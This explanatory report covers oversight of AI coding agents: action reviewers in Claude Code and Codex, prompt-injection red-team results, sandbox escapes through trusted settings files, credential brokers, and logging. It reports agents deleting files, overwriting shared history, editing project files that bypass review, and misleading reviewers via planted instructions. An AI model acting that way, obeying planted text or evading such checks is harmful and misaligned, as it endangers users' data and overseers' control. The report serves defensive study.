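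Auto mode also uses a separate probe to check web pages, files and command output for text meant to take control of the agent before the agent reads them. If the probe finds any, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place. To succeed, a planted instruction therefore has to mislead the agent despite any warning, and the reviewer has to approve the resulting action.

Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, so the reviewer also has to catch wrong guesses of the kind that UnderSpecBench measured.

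### Why the reviewer doesn't see the agent's reasoning

Claude Code shows its reviewer the user's messages, the agent's actions and the instruction file CLAUDE.md, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. An agent trying to delete a branch might falsely state, deliberately or by mistake, that the user had already approved the deletion or that the branch was certainly its own. The reviewer has to judge the deletion against the user's words alone.

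Withholding tool results from the reviewer protects it from most planted instructions, because strangers' text enters the conversation through those results. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's credentials to a website for validation, and the agent tries to do so. The reviewer never sees the file, but it can see that the user didn't ask the agent to send credentials anywhere.

Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. A reviewer that also saw the agent's messages and tool results was worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read and contained the agent's own framing. A reviewer that saw only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

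The design makes it harder for the reviewer to check facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a job, the reviewer can't tell who owns that job, or whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Claude Code now gives the reviewer some of the missing facts. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved work, it tells the reviewer whether the project contains any. The harness collects this information, so the agent can't present it misleadingly.

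Judging a model's actions without seeing its reasoning also complements monitoring that reasoning. The action check may catch a rule violation even when the reasoning hides a bad intention, but it may miss a bad intention that shows only in the reasoning.

### The results from March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | First check alone | Both checks |
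|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. If $m_1$ is the first check's miss rate and $r$ is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second check releases, the final miss rate is

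$$m = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,r \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad r = \frac{0.17 - 0.066}{1 - 0.066} \approx 0.11$$

The second check thus let through about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first had caught, along with about 95% of the false alarms. The first check alone would wrongly block about one harmless call in 12, compared with one in 250 when both are used.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it rests on about nine misses among 52 actions. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it omits any that everyone overlooked.

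In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history on the shared server, which the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The agent and the reviewer are both language models interpreting the same short request, so they may well misread it in the same way.

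Even a low false alarm rate adds up over a session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer was doing real work. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about the same chance of containing a block:

$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^{26} \approx 0.10$$

The Gusto figure therefore can't show how many of the blocks prevented harm.

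### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex's reviewer has a narrower job, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes, because the sandbox already limits what the agent can do without review.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading and ordinary project edits | Requests to leave the sandbox, visit a new website or use certain connected tools |
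| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, the agent's actions and the instruction file | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant actions and results |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Not shown | Not shown |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains why OpenAI has a separate model decide whether to approve an agent's actions. The main agent's job is to finish the task, which pushes it to treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

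An example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use illustrates the workload. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. With manual approval, the user would have had to review the other 720. The reviewer model instead approved 713 of these and denied seven. The agent found another way to proceed after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

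On synthetic tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions but only 0.7% of injected actions that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate for injected actions rose to 9.8%, although they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies tested different cases.

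OpenAI made the opposite choice about tool results and lets its reviewer see them. The reviewer can use them to check facts, such as who owns a job, but they also expose it to text that strangers wrote. OpenAI's own testers were sometimes able to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists four design questions that its tests raised: how much a reviewer should see, when it should step in, what counts as a user's authorisation, and where information may safely go.

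Auto-review protects only people who use it. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports in July that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, most often in Full Access mode without the sandbox or Auto-review. The quotation gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how much either protection would have helped.

### Ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files, with no attacker involved. Each request had a fixed list of targets the agent was allowed to act on, and there were often targets outside the list with very similar names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe.

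| Actions | Unsafe and blocked | Unsafe and allowed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 that the reviewer judged | 27 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped the reviewer | 0 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

The mock projects kept their lists of jobs and of stored files in ordinary project files. When the agent couldn't find the usual tool for deleting something, it sometimes edited the list directly, and auto mode treated this as routine coding. Project edits are exempt on the assumption that a developer can inspect and undo them later, but that doesn't help if an edit immediately affects a running system.

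The unreviewed edits account for 51 of the 115 misses, or 44%. Even if the reviewer had blocked every unsafe edit, auto mode would still have missed 64 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 45%. Deciding whether an action was safe often required knowing who owned a job or branch, and auto mode doesn't show the reviewer the tool results that contain this information.

Ji and colleagues say their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together. Their rate also counts actions the reviewer never saw. They used one model and ran each request once. Another model judged the actions and agreed with a human on 44 of 50. Claude Code has changed since April, but as of November it still exempted ordinary project edits from review.

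The overall benefit on these requests was small. The agent finished 32.8% of them safely in auto mode, versus 29.7% with permission checks bypassed. The reviewer prevented some harm but also blocked some actions the tasks needed.

### Deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project and its rules for handling data. Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the attacks Anthropic had seen and those it hadn't, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

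The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic's changes work beyond the examples it had received. But the figures come from Anthropic, and Apollo Research gives none in its own account. Because Apollo inserted the dangerous actions, the test measured whether the reviewer would stop them, not how often an agent would attempt them.

Trajectory Labs tested the agent and the reviewer together in July, in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. It ran each of 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking private data or committing fraud.

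None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In Codex, 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with Full Access.

The same evaluation shows that auto mode contributed little to the zero success rate, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The Codex figures are stronger evidence that a reviewer helps. The attack success rate was 69% lower under Auto-review than under Full Access, but Full Access also removes the sandbox, which may account for some of the difference.

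The zero is also less precise than 720 attempts suggest. Trying one scenario ten times mainly shows how the agent handles that scenario. If a share $p$ of all such scenarios could succeed, the chance of drawing 72 that all fail is $(1-p)^{72}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper end of the usual confidence limit:

$$(1-p)^{72} = 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/72} \approx 0.041$$

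A true rate of about 4% is therefore compatible with the result. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would lower the upper limit to 0.4%. Neither limit applies to an attacker who adapts to the model being tested, because Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

The comparison between products has further limits. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection, so the test left out safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. This matters because the OpenAI model did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI also updated Auto-review after the test, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the result.

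### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for any harm and how serious the harm was, with "serious" meaning at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manually approved sessions.

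This result points the same way as Anthropic's controlled study, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have worked on more sensitive systems, where mistakes do more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more auto mode sessions for minor problems, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it compared or how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

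### Tests by outside researchers

Most attack tests can't show whether the reviewer is good or the agent just rarely attempts anything dangerous. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by testing defences on actions that the agent might never have proposed. In one task, a user asks an assistant to adjust a rent payment to match the landlord's letter. The task needs one change to one payment. The researchers also proposed other amounts, payments and recipients, and recorded which ones each defence would allow.

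They weighted each unneeded action by its possible harm, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. Their main score is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{total weight of unneeded actions allowed}}{\text{total weight of unneeded actions proposed}}$$

Auto mode scored 0.30, while four other defences in their standard set-ups scored between 0.08 and 0.13. A simple list that allowed each task's tools by name, without checking the details of each call, scored 0.36. Auto mode also allowed every action needed for 74 of 581 attacks (12.7%), though these attacks would succeed only if the agent followed the planted instructions.

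In return, auto mode interfered with the agent's work less than most of the other defences did. It lowered the agent's task completion rate by 3.4 percentage points, while the most disruptive defence lowered it by as much as 46.4. Sharma and colleagues used office tasks instead of coding, and could score auto mode only on actions that they got the agent to propose. Their results suggest that auto mode limits interruptions to useful work by allowing a lot of unnecessary authority.

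Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, identify a limit of any reviewer that judges only the text of a command. A developer might ask the agent to clear out old build files. The usual command deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because the project's own script determines what the command deletes. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command can't tell these cases apart.

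On 682 tasks from a published benchmark, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval. On a second set, where the harm lay inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the reviewer was an OpenAI model, so these rates don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. The runs without approval also used a different harness, which makes the small differences hard to interpret.

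Their alternative runs each command in an isolated copy, records what the command changes and shows those changes to the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks the command, the harness restores the earlier state. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with this check, using the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. They did not test the method against attackers who adapted to it. The method also can't undo effects outside the copy, so they blocked network access during the trial run.

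The comparison leaves out Auto-review because most of the harm in the tasks happened inside the project folder, where Codex's default settings let the agent act without review.

### Why the measurements differ

The tests counted different failures, so the results in this table don't form a ranking.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | The reviewer allowed a real overeager action | 17% |
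| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Auto mode allowed an unsafe action, whether or not it reviewed it | 81% |
| Apollo Research, reported August 2026 | The reviewer allowed an inserted attack | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| Trajectory Labs, July 2026 | The attack achieved its harmful goal | 0% in auto mode, 5.83% with Auto-review, 19.03% with Full Access |
| Flagged sessions, May and June 2026 | The session contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested | 2.4% in auto mode, 6.3% with manual approval |
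| Sharma and colleagues, September 2026 | Auto mode allowed every action that an attack needed | 12.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | The task ended in harm | 14.8% and 62.7% on two sets, with substitute models |

For an injection to succeed, the agent has to follow it and the reviewer has to let the resulting action through:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{agent follows it}) \times P(\text{reviewer allows it} \mid \text{agent follows it})$$

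Apollo measured something close to the second factor, while Trajectory Labs measured the product. For a rough illustration, take the 0.09% success rate with checks bypassed as the first factor and the 12.7% from the office tasks as the second. The expected number of successes in 720 attempts would then be

$$720 \times 0.0009 \times 0.127 \approx 0.08$$

So a reviewer that let through one attack in eight would still usually score zero. Ambiguous tasks have no such first filter, because the agent interprets the action as what the user wants and goes ahead. This helps explain why the same product can do well against planted instructions but badly on vague requests.

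### Whether a reviewer is a security boundary

Willison quotes two Anthropic employees who made strong claims for auto mode. Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and another employee suggested that Anthropic should have titled its August article "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a malicious package whose instructions present a harmful download as a normal step before running the tests, and says he can't see how any version of auto mode could protect against it. The repository session carries the same risk, because a reviewer that hasn't seen the downloaded code has little basis for rejecting a plausible setup step. Willison would rather deny the agent access to dangerous data and tools.

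The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that, after auto mode became the default, Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in 60–80% of attempts across three tests of five runs each. Rehberger says Anthropic replied that auto mode exists for convenience and that its reviewer catches what it can, but that it is "not a security guarantee".

The companies agree with that reply in their documentation. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises against using it to replace review of sensitive operations. OpenAI calls Auto-review "not a deterministic security guarantee". The companies and their critics mostly agree that a reviewer isn't a security boundary. They disagree more about how much a user can safely leave to it, which matters because many people now use auto mode without having chosen it.

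A security boundary has to hold even against a persuasive attacker, but a model's verdict depends on the text it is given. Anthropic has added "hard denies", a category of actions that the reviewer is designed never to approve in auto mode, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user's apparent consent cannot override this rule, but the reviewer still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category.

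A limit that the user states in conversation is weaker still. If she types "don't push", the reviewer will treat that as a reason to block attempts to publish code, but the message may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. A sandbox that blocks access to the developer's server keys gives stronger protection, because it works even when the reviewer approves the wrong command.

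## Sandboxes, separate accounts and monitoring

Permission rules in the harness can't control what a script does once it is running. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) therefore recommends enforcing the main limits in the operating system. Every program must go through the operating system to open a file or make a network connection, so a limit there applies no matter how the program was started.

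### What each kind of limit stops

The kernel, the core of the operating system, applies a sandbox's rules to a process and to any other processes that process starts. If one of them tries to open a file outside the permitted folders, the kernel returns an error. Sandboxes often limit network access by sending all connections through a proxy, a program that blocks any site not on its list. A container gives a group of processes its own view of the disk but shares the computer's kernel. A virtual machine runs a second operating system with its own kernel.

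In the repository session, suppose a line planted in the README leads the agent to run a harmful setup script:

| Limit | What it stops | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted folders | The script can't read the developer's server keys or change files elsewhere in her account. | The script can still change the project itself. |
| Permitted network destinations | The script can't open a connection to the attacker's own server. | The agent can still install a malicious package from the permitted registry. |
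| Container | The script sees only the files the developer has put in the container. | A flaw in the shared kernel could let the script out. |
| Virtual machine | A flaw in the machine's own kernel doesn't by itself expose the developer's computer. | The script can misuse anything she has put inside, and she may later run the altered code outside. |

NVIDIA recommends virtual machines because coding agents run arbitrary code by design, which gives an attacker a chance to target the kernel. It finds that virtual machines often add modest overhead compared with calling the model.

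A list of permitted sites doesn't block harmful uses of those sites. In Guan's attacks on build systems, the agents published stolen credentials through GitHub, which they needed for their work. Large code-hosting and cloud-storage services let anyone open an account, so permitting the whole service also permits traffic to an attacker's account. The developer in the example session needs only the package registry, and a company could narrow access further by running its own registry of packages it has checked. If an agent must use a broad service, keeping secrets out of the sandbox is safer than relying on the list.

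In October 2026, GitHub also released a local sandbox for its Copilot agent on Windows, macOS and Linux (GitHub, 2026). It can limit the agent's access to files, the internet, the local network and saved GitHub logins, and a company can set rules that its developers can't weaken. Unlike Claude Code's shell sandbox, it also covers, where supported, connected tools that run on the developer's computer.

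Copilot's sandbox uses Microsoft Execution Containers, which translate one policy into each operating system's own controls. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent may need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site works, and it may decide that changing it is the quickest way to finish. A read-only rule lets the agent read the configuration but not change it, which protects the server even when no attacker is involved.

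### Files that other programs trust

A sandbox can work as configured and still let an attacker reach the rest of the computer. On 20 July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven findings about Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in almost every case the agent wrote something that a program outside the sandbox later ran or trusted, so it didn't have to break the sandbox itself.

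Code editors and other developer tools load settings from a project folder, and some settings can start programs. These tools were designed for settings that a person had written and reviewed. In the repository session, the agent can write only in the project folder. But if a planted line leads it to change a settings file there, the developer's editor could start a program with all of her permissions when it reads the file.

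Besides project settings, some findings involved sandboxes whose lists of forbidden operations left a few out, commands that a product treated as safe because of their names, or powerful background services that the agent could use to act on its behalf.

| Product | Findings | Status that Pillar listed |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Three, plus one shared with Codex and Gemini CLI | Fixed |
| Codex | One, plus the shared one | Fixed, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
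| Gemini CLI | The shared one | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Two | Google accepted both as valid but lowered their severity, and Pillar listed no fix |

Google considered the Antigravity flaws difficult to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get her to trust a malicious repository. This reasoning is weak for coding agents because developers routinely work in unfamiliar repositories, as the developer in the example session does in her first minute.

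The fixes address particular routes, and other programs on the same computer may trust other files, so the sandbox's limits have to cover anything the host will act on. NVIDIA had recommended in January that an agent should never be able to change its own configuration files or extensions, even with the user's approval, and that the limits should cover the whole editor and everything it starts. Cohen and colleagues also want helper programs to run under the agent's policy. Pillar has a commercial interest because it sells a product that monitors these handoffs, but NVIDIA's earlier advice and the vendors' fixes support its main point.

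NVIDIA's rule is stricter than the example policy, which let the developer approve changes to instruction files. The rule removes the risk that she approves a bad change out of habit, but she would have to make some edits by hand when she asks an agent to set up the project's automation.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

Programs often receive passwords and keys through environment variables, named values that one program passes to the programs it starts. This is reasonable when a company runs only its own code, but an agent with a shell can print the values.

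Blocking the network doesn't fully stop an agent from leaking credentials. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of tests, mostly of agents that people reach through a chat service. Even when network limits prevented a direct connection, the testers could often get an agent to reveal credentials in its replies. This route is more dangerous when many people can talk to the agent, because the attacker has to read those replies, and a stranger who can only plant a line in a README can't see the developer's chat. NVIDIA found several agents that held one employee's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network.

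Suppose half the tests in the example session need a cloud database. The developer has three ways to provide access:

- She can put her own long-lived key in the sandbox. Anyone who copies it can use it from another computer until someone cancels it.
- She can create a short-lived token for this task, limited to reading a test database, so a stolen copy is of little use.
- She can use a broker, a program outside the sandbox that holds the secret. The agent sends its request without a credential. The broker checks the request, adds the credential, forwards it to the database and returns the result.

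Under the last arrangement, the agent cannot leak the secret because it never has it. Brokers can also issue short-lived tokens, which NVIDIA recommends, though the agent may then be able to see them.

A broker can become a confused deputy. If it forwards every request to the database, a hijacked agent can use it to delete the data without seeing the password. The broker needs a narrow policy, such as allowing access to only one test database and forbidding deletions, and must enforce it in ordinary software, as Quarkslab's repaired medical assistant did.

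NVIDIA advises starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only what the current task requires. It also advises deleting and rebuilding sandboxes after each task or on a schedule, such as weekly. An old sandbox may still hold tokens and private code from earlier jobs, and an attacker who hijacks the agent would get those too.

### Separate accounts and logged-out browsers

Folder limits offer less protection when a desktop agent works through accounts the user is already logged into, as in the refund story. One remedy is to treat the agent as another user of the computer, with its own account, desktop and permissions.

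In late 2025, Microsoft began testing an "agent workspace" in Windows, in which the agent works in a separate session while the user does something else (*Experimental Agentic Features*, 2025). As of December 2025, the feature was a preview, off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. An agent could request access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. For each agent, the user could choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it.

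That choice covers all six folders, so a user who wants an agent to sort her photos may also give it access to her tax returns. Forever Security found a planted instruction file in the Downloads folder on a customer's machine. By default, the agent can also use any application installed for all users, but an administrator can install applications for particular accounts instead.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) extends the idea to Execution Containers. A separate session keeps the agent away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard input, and Windows records the agent's activity under the agent's own identity. Microsoft planned to begin with sessions that have no interactive desktop, which suit background jobs better than agents that click through programs. Microsoft also rents companies separate cloud computers for agents, so an attacker who takes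 over an agent reaches only a disposable machine.

Execution Containers became generally available in October 2026, but some management tools were not yet available. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft would "soon" let companies manage the containers through Intune, its service for administering employees' computers.

Apple is narrowing what an agent's application can reach inside the user's account. In macOS 27.2, one switch lets an application read and send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other application. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, explains that the next version separates assistive technology from automation. Users will be able to choose which applications an automation tool may control, for example Mail but not Messages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple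 splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, links the change to concern about agents.

A macOS beta in December added a similar choice for files, letting applications request particular sensitive folders instead of access to the full disk, according to *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026). These changes reduce what a hijacked agent can misuse, but they don't limit what it does with an application the user has allowed. An agent with access to Mail could still send a message in the user's name.

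The agent's access to browser logins needs a separate limit. A website usually recognises a returning user by a token saved in her browser. If the agent uses a browser without those tokens, a malicious page can't make it open her email or bank account. Codex includes such a browser. An agent with its own user account on the computer normally starts with one too, because browsers store logins separately for each user account.

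Some tasks need a login. An agent in a logged-out browser couldn't have continued the refund conversation, for example. The user could sign in to only the shop in the agent's browser. A hijacked agent could then misuse her shop account, but not the dozens of other accounts open in her own browser.

### What restriction costs

Developers often turn limits off because they expect them to get in the way. In August 2026, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much they do. The researchers, from the company Accomplish AI, ran 12 models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Each model ran in one fixed harness and tried every task three times under each of three policies:

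| Policy | Privileges | Network | Writing files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Administrator | Any site | Anywhere |
| Non-root | Ordinary user | Any site | Wherever an ordinary user may write |
| NIST-derived high | Ordinary user, with further routes to administrator rights removed | 205 permitted domains | Work folders, and some temporary and cache folders |

The operating system enforced the policies, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent discovered a limit only when an action failed.

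Every model solved fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest policy. Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Seven tasks had become impossible because their instructions required something the policy prohibited, such as installing a program in a protected folder. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 still had a solution, and on those the average results were:

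| Outcome | Control | Non-root | NIST-derived high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 points of the 7.4-point drop in success. Adding the network and file limits, together with the tighter privilege rules, lowered success by another 1.8 points. The developer in the example session probably runs her agent as an ordinary user already, so on this evidence, confining it further would make it fail few additional tasks.

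The bill may still rise. Grok 4.5 lost the least success, but one pass through the 89 tasks went from $46.20 to $123.49. Dividing by the number of tasks solved combines the two effects:

$$\frac{46.20}{0.820 \times 89} \approx 0.63 \qquad\qquad \frac{123.49}{0.749 \times 89} \approx 1.85$$

Each solved task thus cost about $0.63 without restrictions and $1.85 with them. For GPT-5.6 Luna, whose success rate fell 18.0 points, the cost per solved task rose from $0.21 to $0.32 by the same calculation. A company choosing a model from unrestricted test scores could therefore pick the wrong one for its own policy.

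Agents rarely gave up when an action failed. The researchers read 200 restricted runs by Luna on two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent couldn't install it. Median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, while the success rate stayed at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

The losses were also predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where it did, the success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company can therefore test its usual procedures under a new policy before giving the work to an agent, and adjust the policy or the procedures where they conflict.

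Davidovich and colleagues also counted refused operations. Of the 3,204 runs under the strictest policy, 2,051 had complete records, and about a third of those (675) contained at least one refusal. Network refusals appeared in 500 runs, privilege refusals in 283 and file refusals in 158. Runs with network refusals averaged 10.5 refused connections because the agents kept trying. The agents didn't know the rules, so these refusals aren't evidence of disobedience.

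The study measured how much the limits hindered agents' work, but not how much protection the limits provided. Even the strictest policy let agents read any file an ordinary user could, so it would not by itself have hidden the developer's server keys. Many of the benchmark's tasks also assume administrator privileges, so the results may exaggerate how much the limits would hinder everyday programming.

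### What to log

Agents will sometimes do harm without exceeding the limits set on them, so someone has to be able to detect it. If an agent shares the developer's account, ordinary system records attribute everything it does to her. Giving the agent a separate account solves this. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes another solution, in which Windows tags the processes an agent starts within the user's own session.

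An investigator would need to connect what the agent read to what the computer then did, as Block found after its own exercise. A useful log therefore contains:

- the user's request, the agent's tool calls and the source of any outside text it read
- the processes that each command started and the files they changed
- the connections they made or attempted
- the credentials the agent received or used
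- every approval, and every change to permissions or instruction files

The log shouldn't contain the credentials themselves, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Microsoft's design principles for Windows call for a tamper-evident record. Cohen and colleagues also propose recording whether a file came from the user, the repository or the agent. That would help with attacks like those Pillar found, where the harmful program starts outside the sandbox and may look unrelated to the agent.

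### Which behaviour is unusual

Coding agents routinely start unfamiliar programs, download packages and retry failed commands, so these actions are poor signs of an attack. In *Permission Denied*, an alert on every blocked connection would have fired in 24% of the fully recorded runs, although nobody was attacking the agents.

The attacks described earlier suggest better signs:

- A process that the agent started opens a password store or the browser's saved logins, although the task has no use for them.
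- The agent changes its own settings or schedules work for after the task.
- A program outside the sandbox runs a file that the agent has just written.
- A connection to an unfamiliar server stays open after the task ends.

Legitimate work can produce any of these signals, and they have no published false alarm rates, so a company would have to test them on its own agents' normal activity. An approved service's own records are more useful for detecting leaks through that service, because they can show an agent sharing a document with an outsider or publishing to a repository it has never used.

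The credential theft that Field Effect reportedly caught happened too quickly for a person to stop. Software would have to pause the agent automatically at the strongest signs of an attack and let a person investigate afterwards. Network limits help give defenders time to respond. When they were in force, NVIDIA's testers had to work through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

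### How to revoke an agent's access

Closing the chat window may not stop a hijacked agent, since attackers got both OpenClaw and NanoClaw to keep working for them afterwards. The cases and NVIDIA's advice on credentials suggest this order:

1. Stop the agent's processes and disconnect its sandbox, or the whole computer if the agent ran without one.
2. Cancel its tokens at the services that issued them and end its logged-in browser sessions. Deleting a token from the computer doesn't disable a copy that an attacker has taken.
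3. Save the logs and a copy of the sandbox for investigation.
4. Check for scheduled tasks, altered instruction files, new allow rules and project files that other programs run automatically.
5. Rebuild the sandbox from a copy known to be clean, and review any code the agent published before colleagues run it.

How much of this falls on the developer depends on how she set up the agent before the session. If the agent had its own account and one short-lived token, she can disable both and leave her other credentials alone. If it ran with her full permissions, she has to assume an attacker has every key and login it could read, and replace them all.
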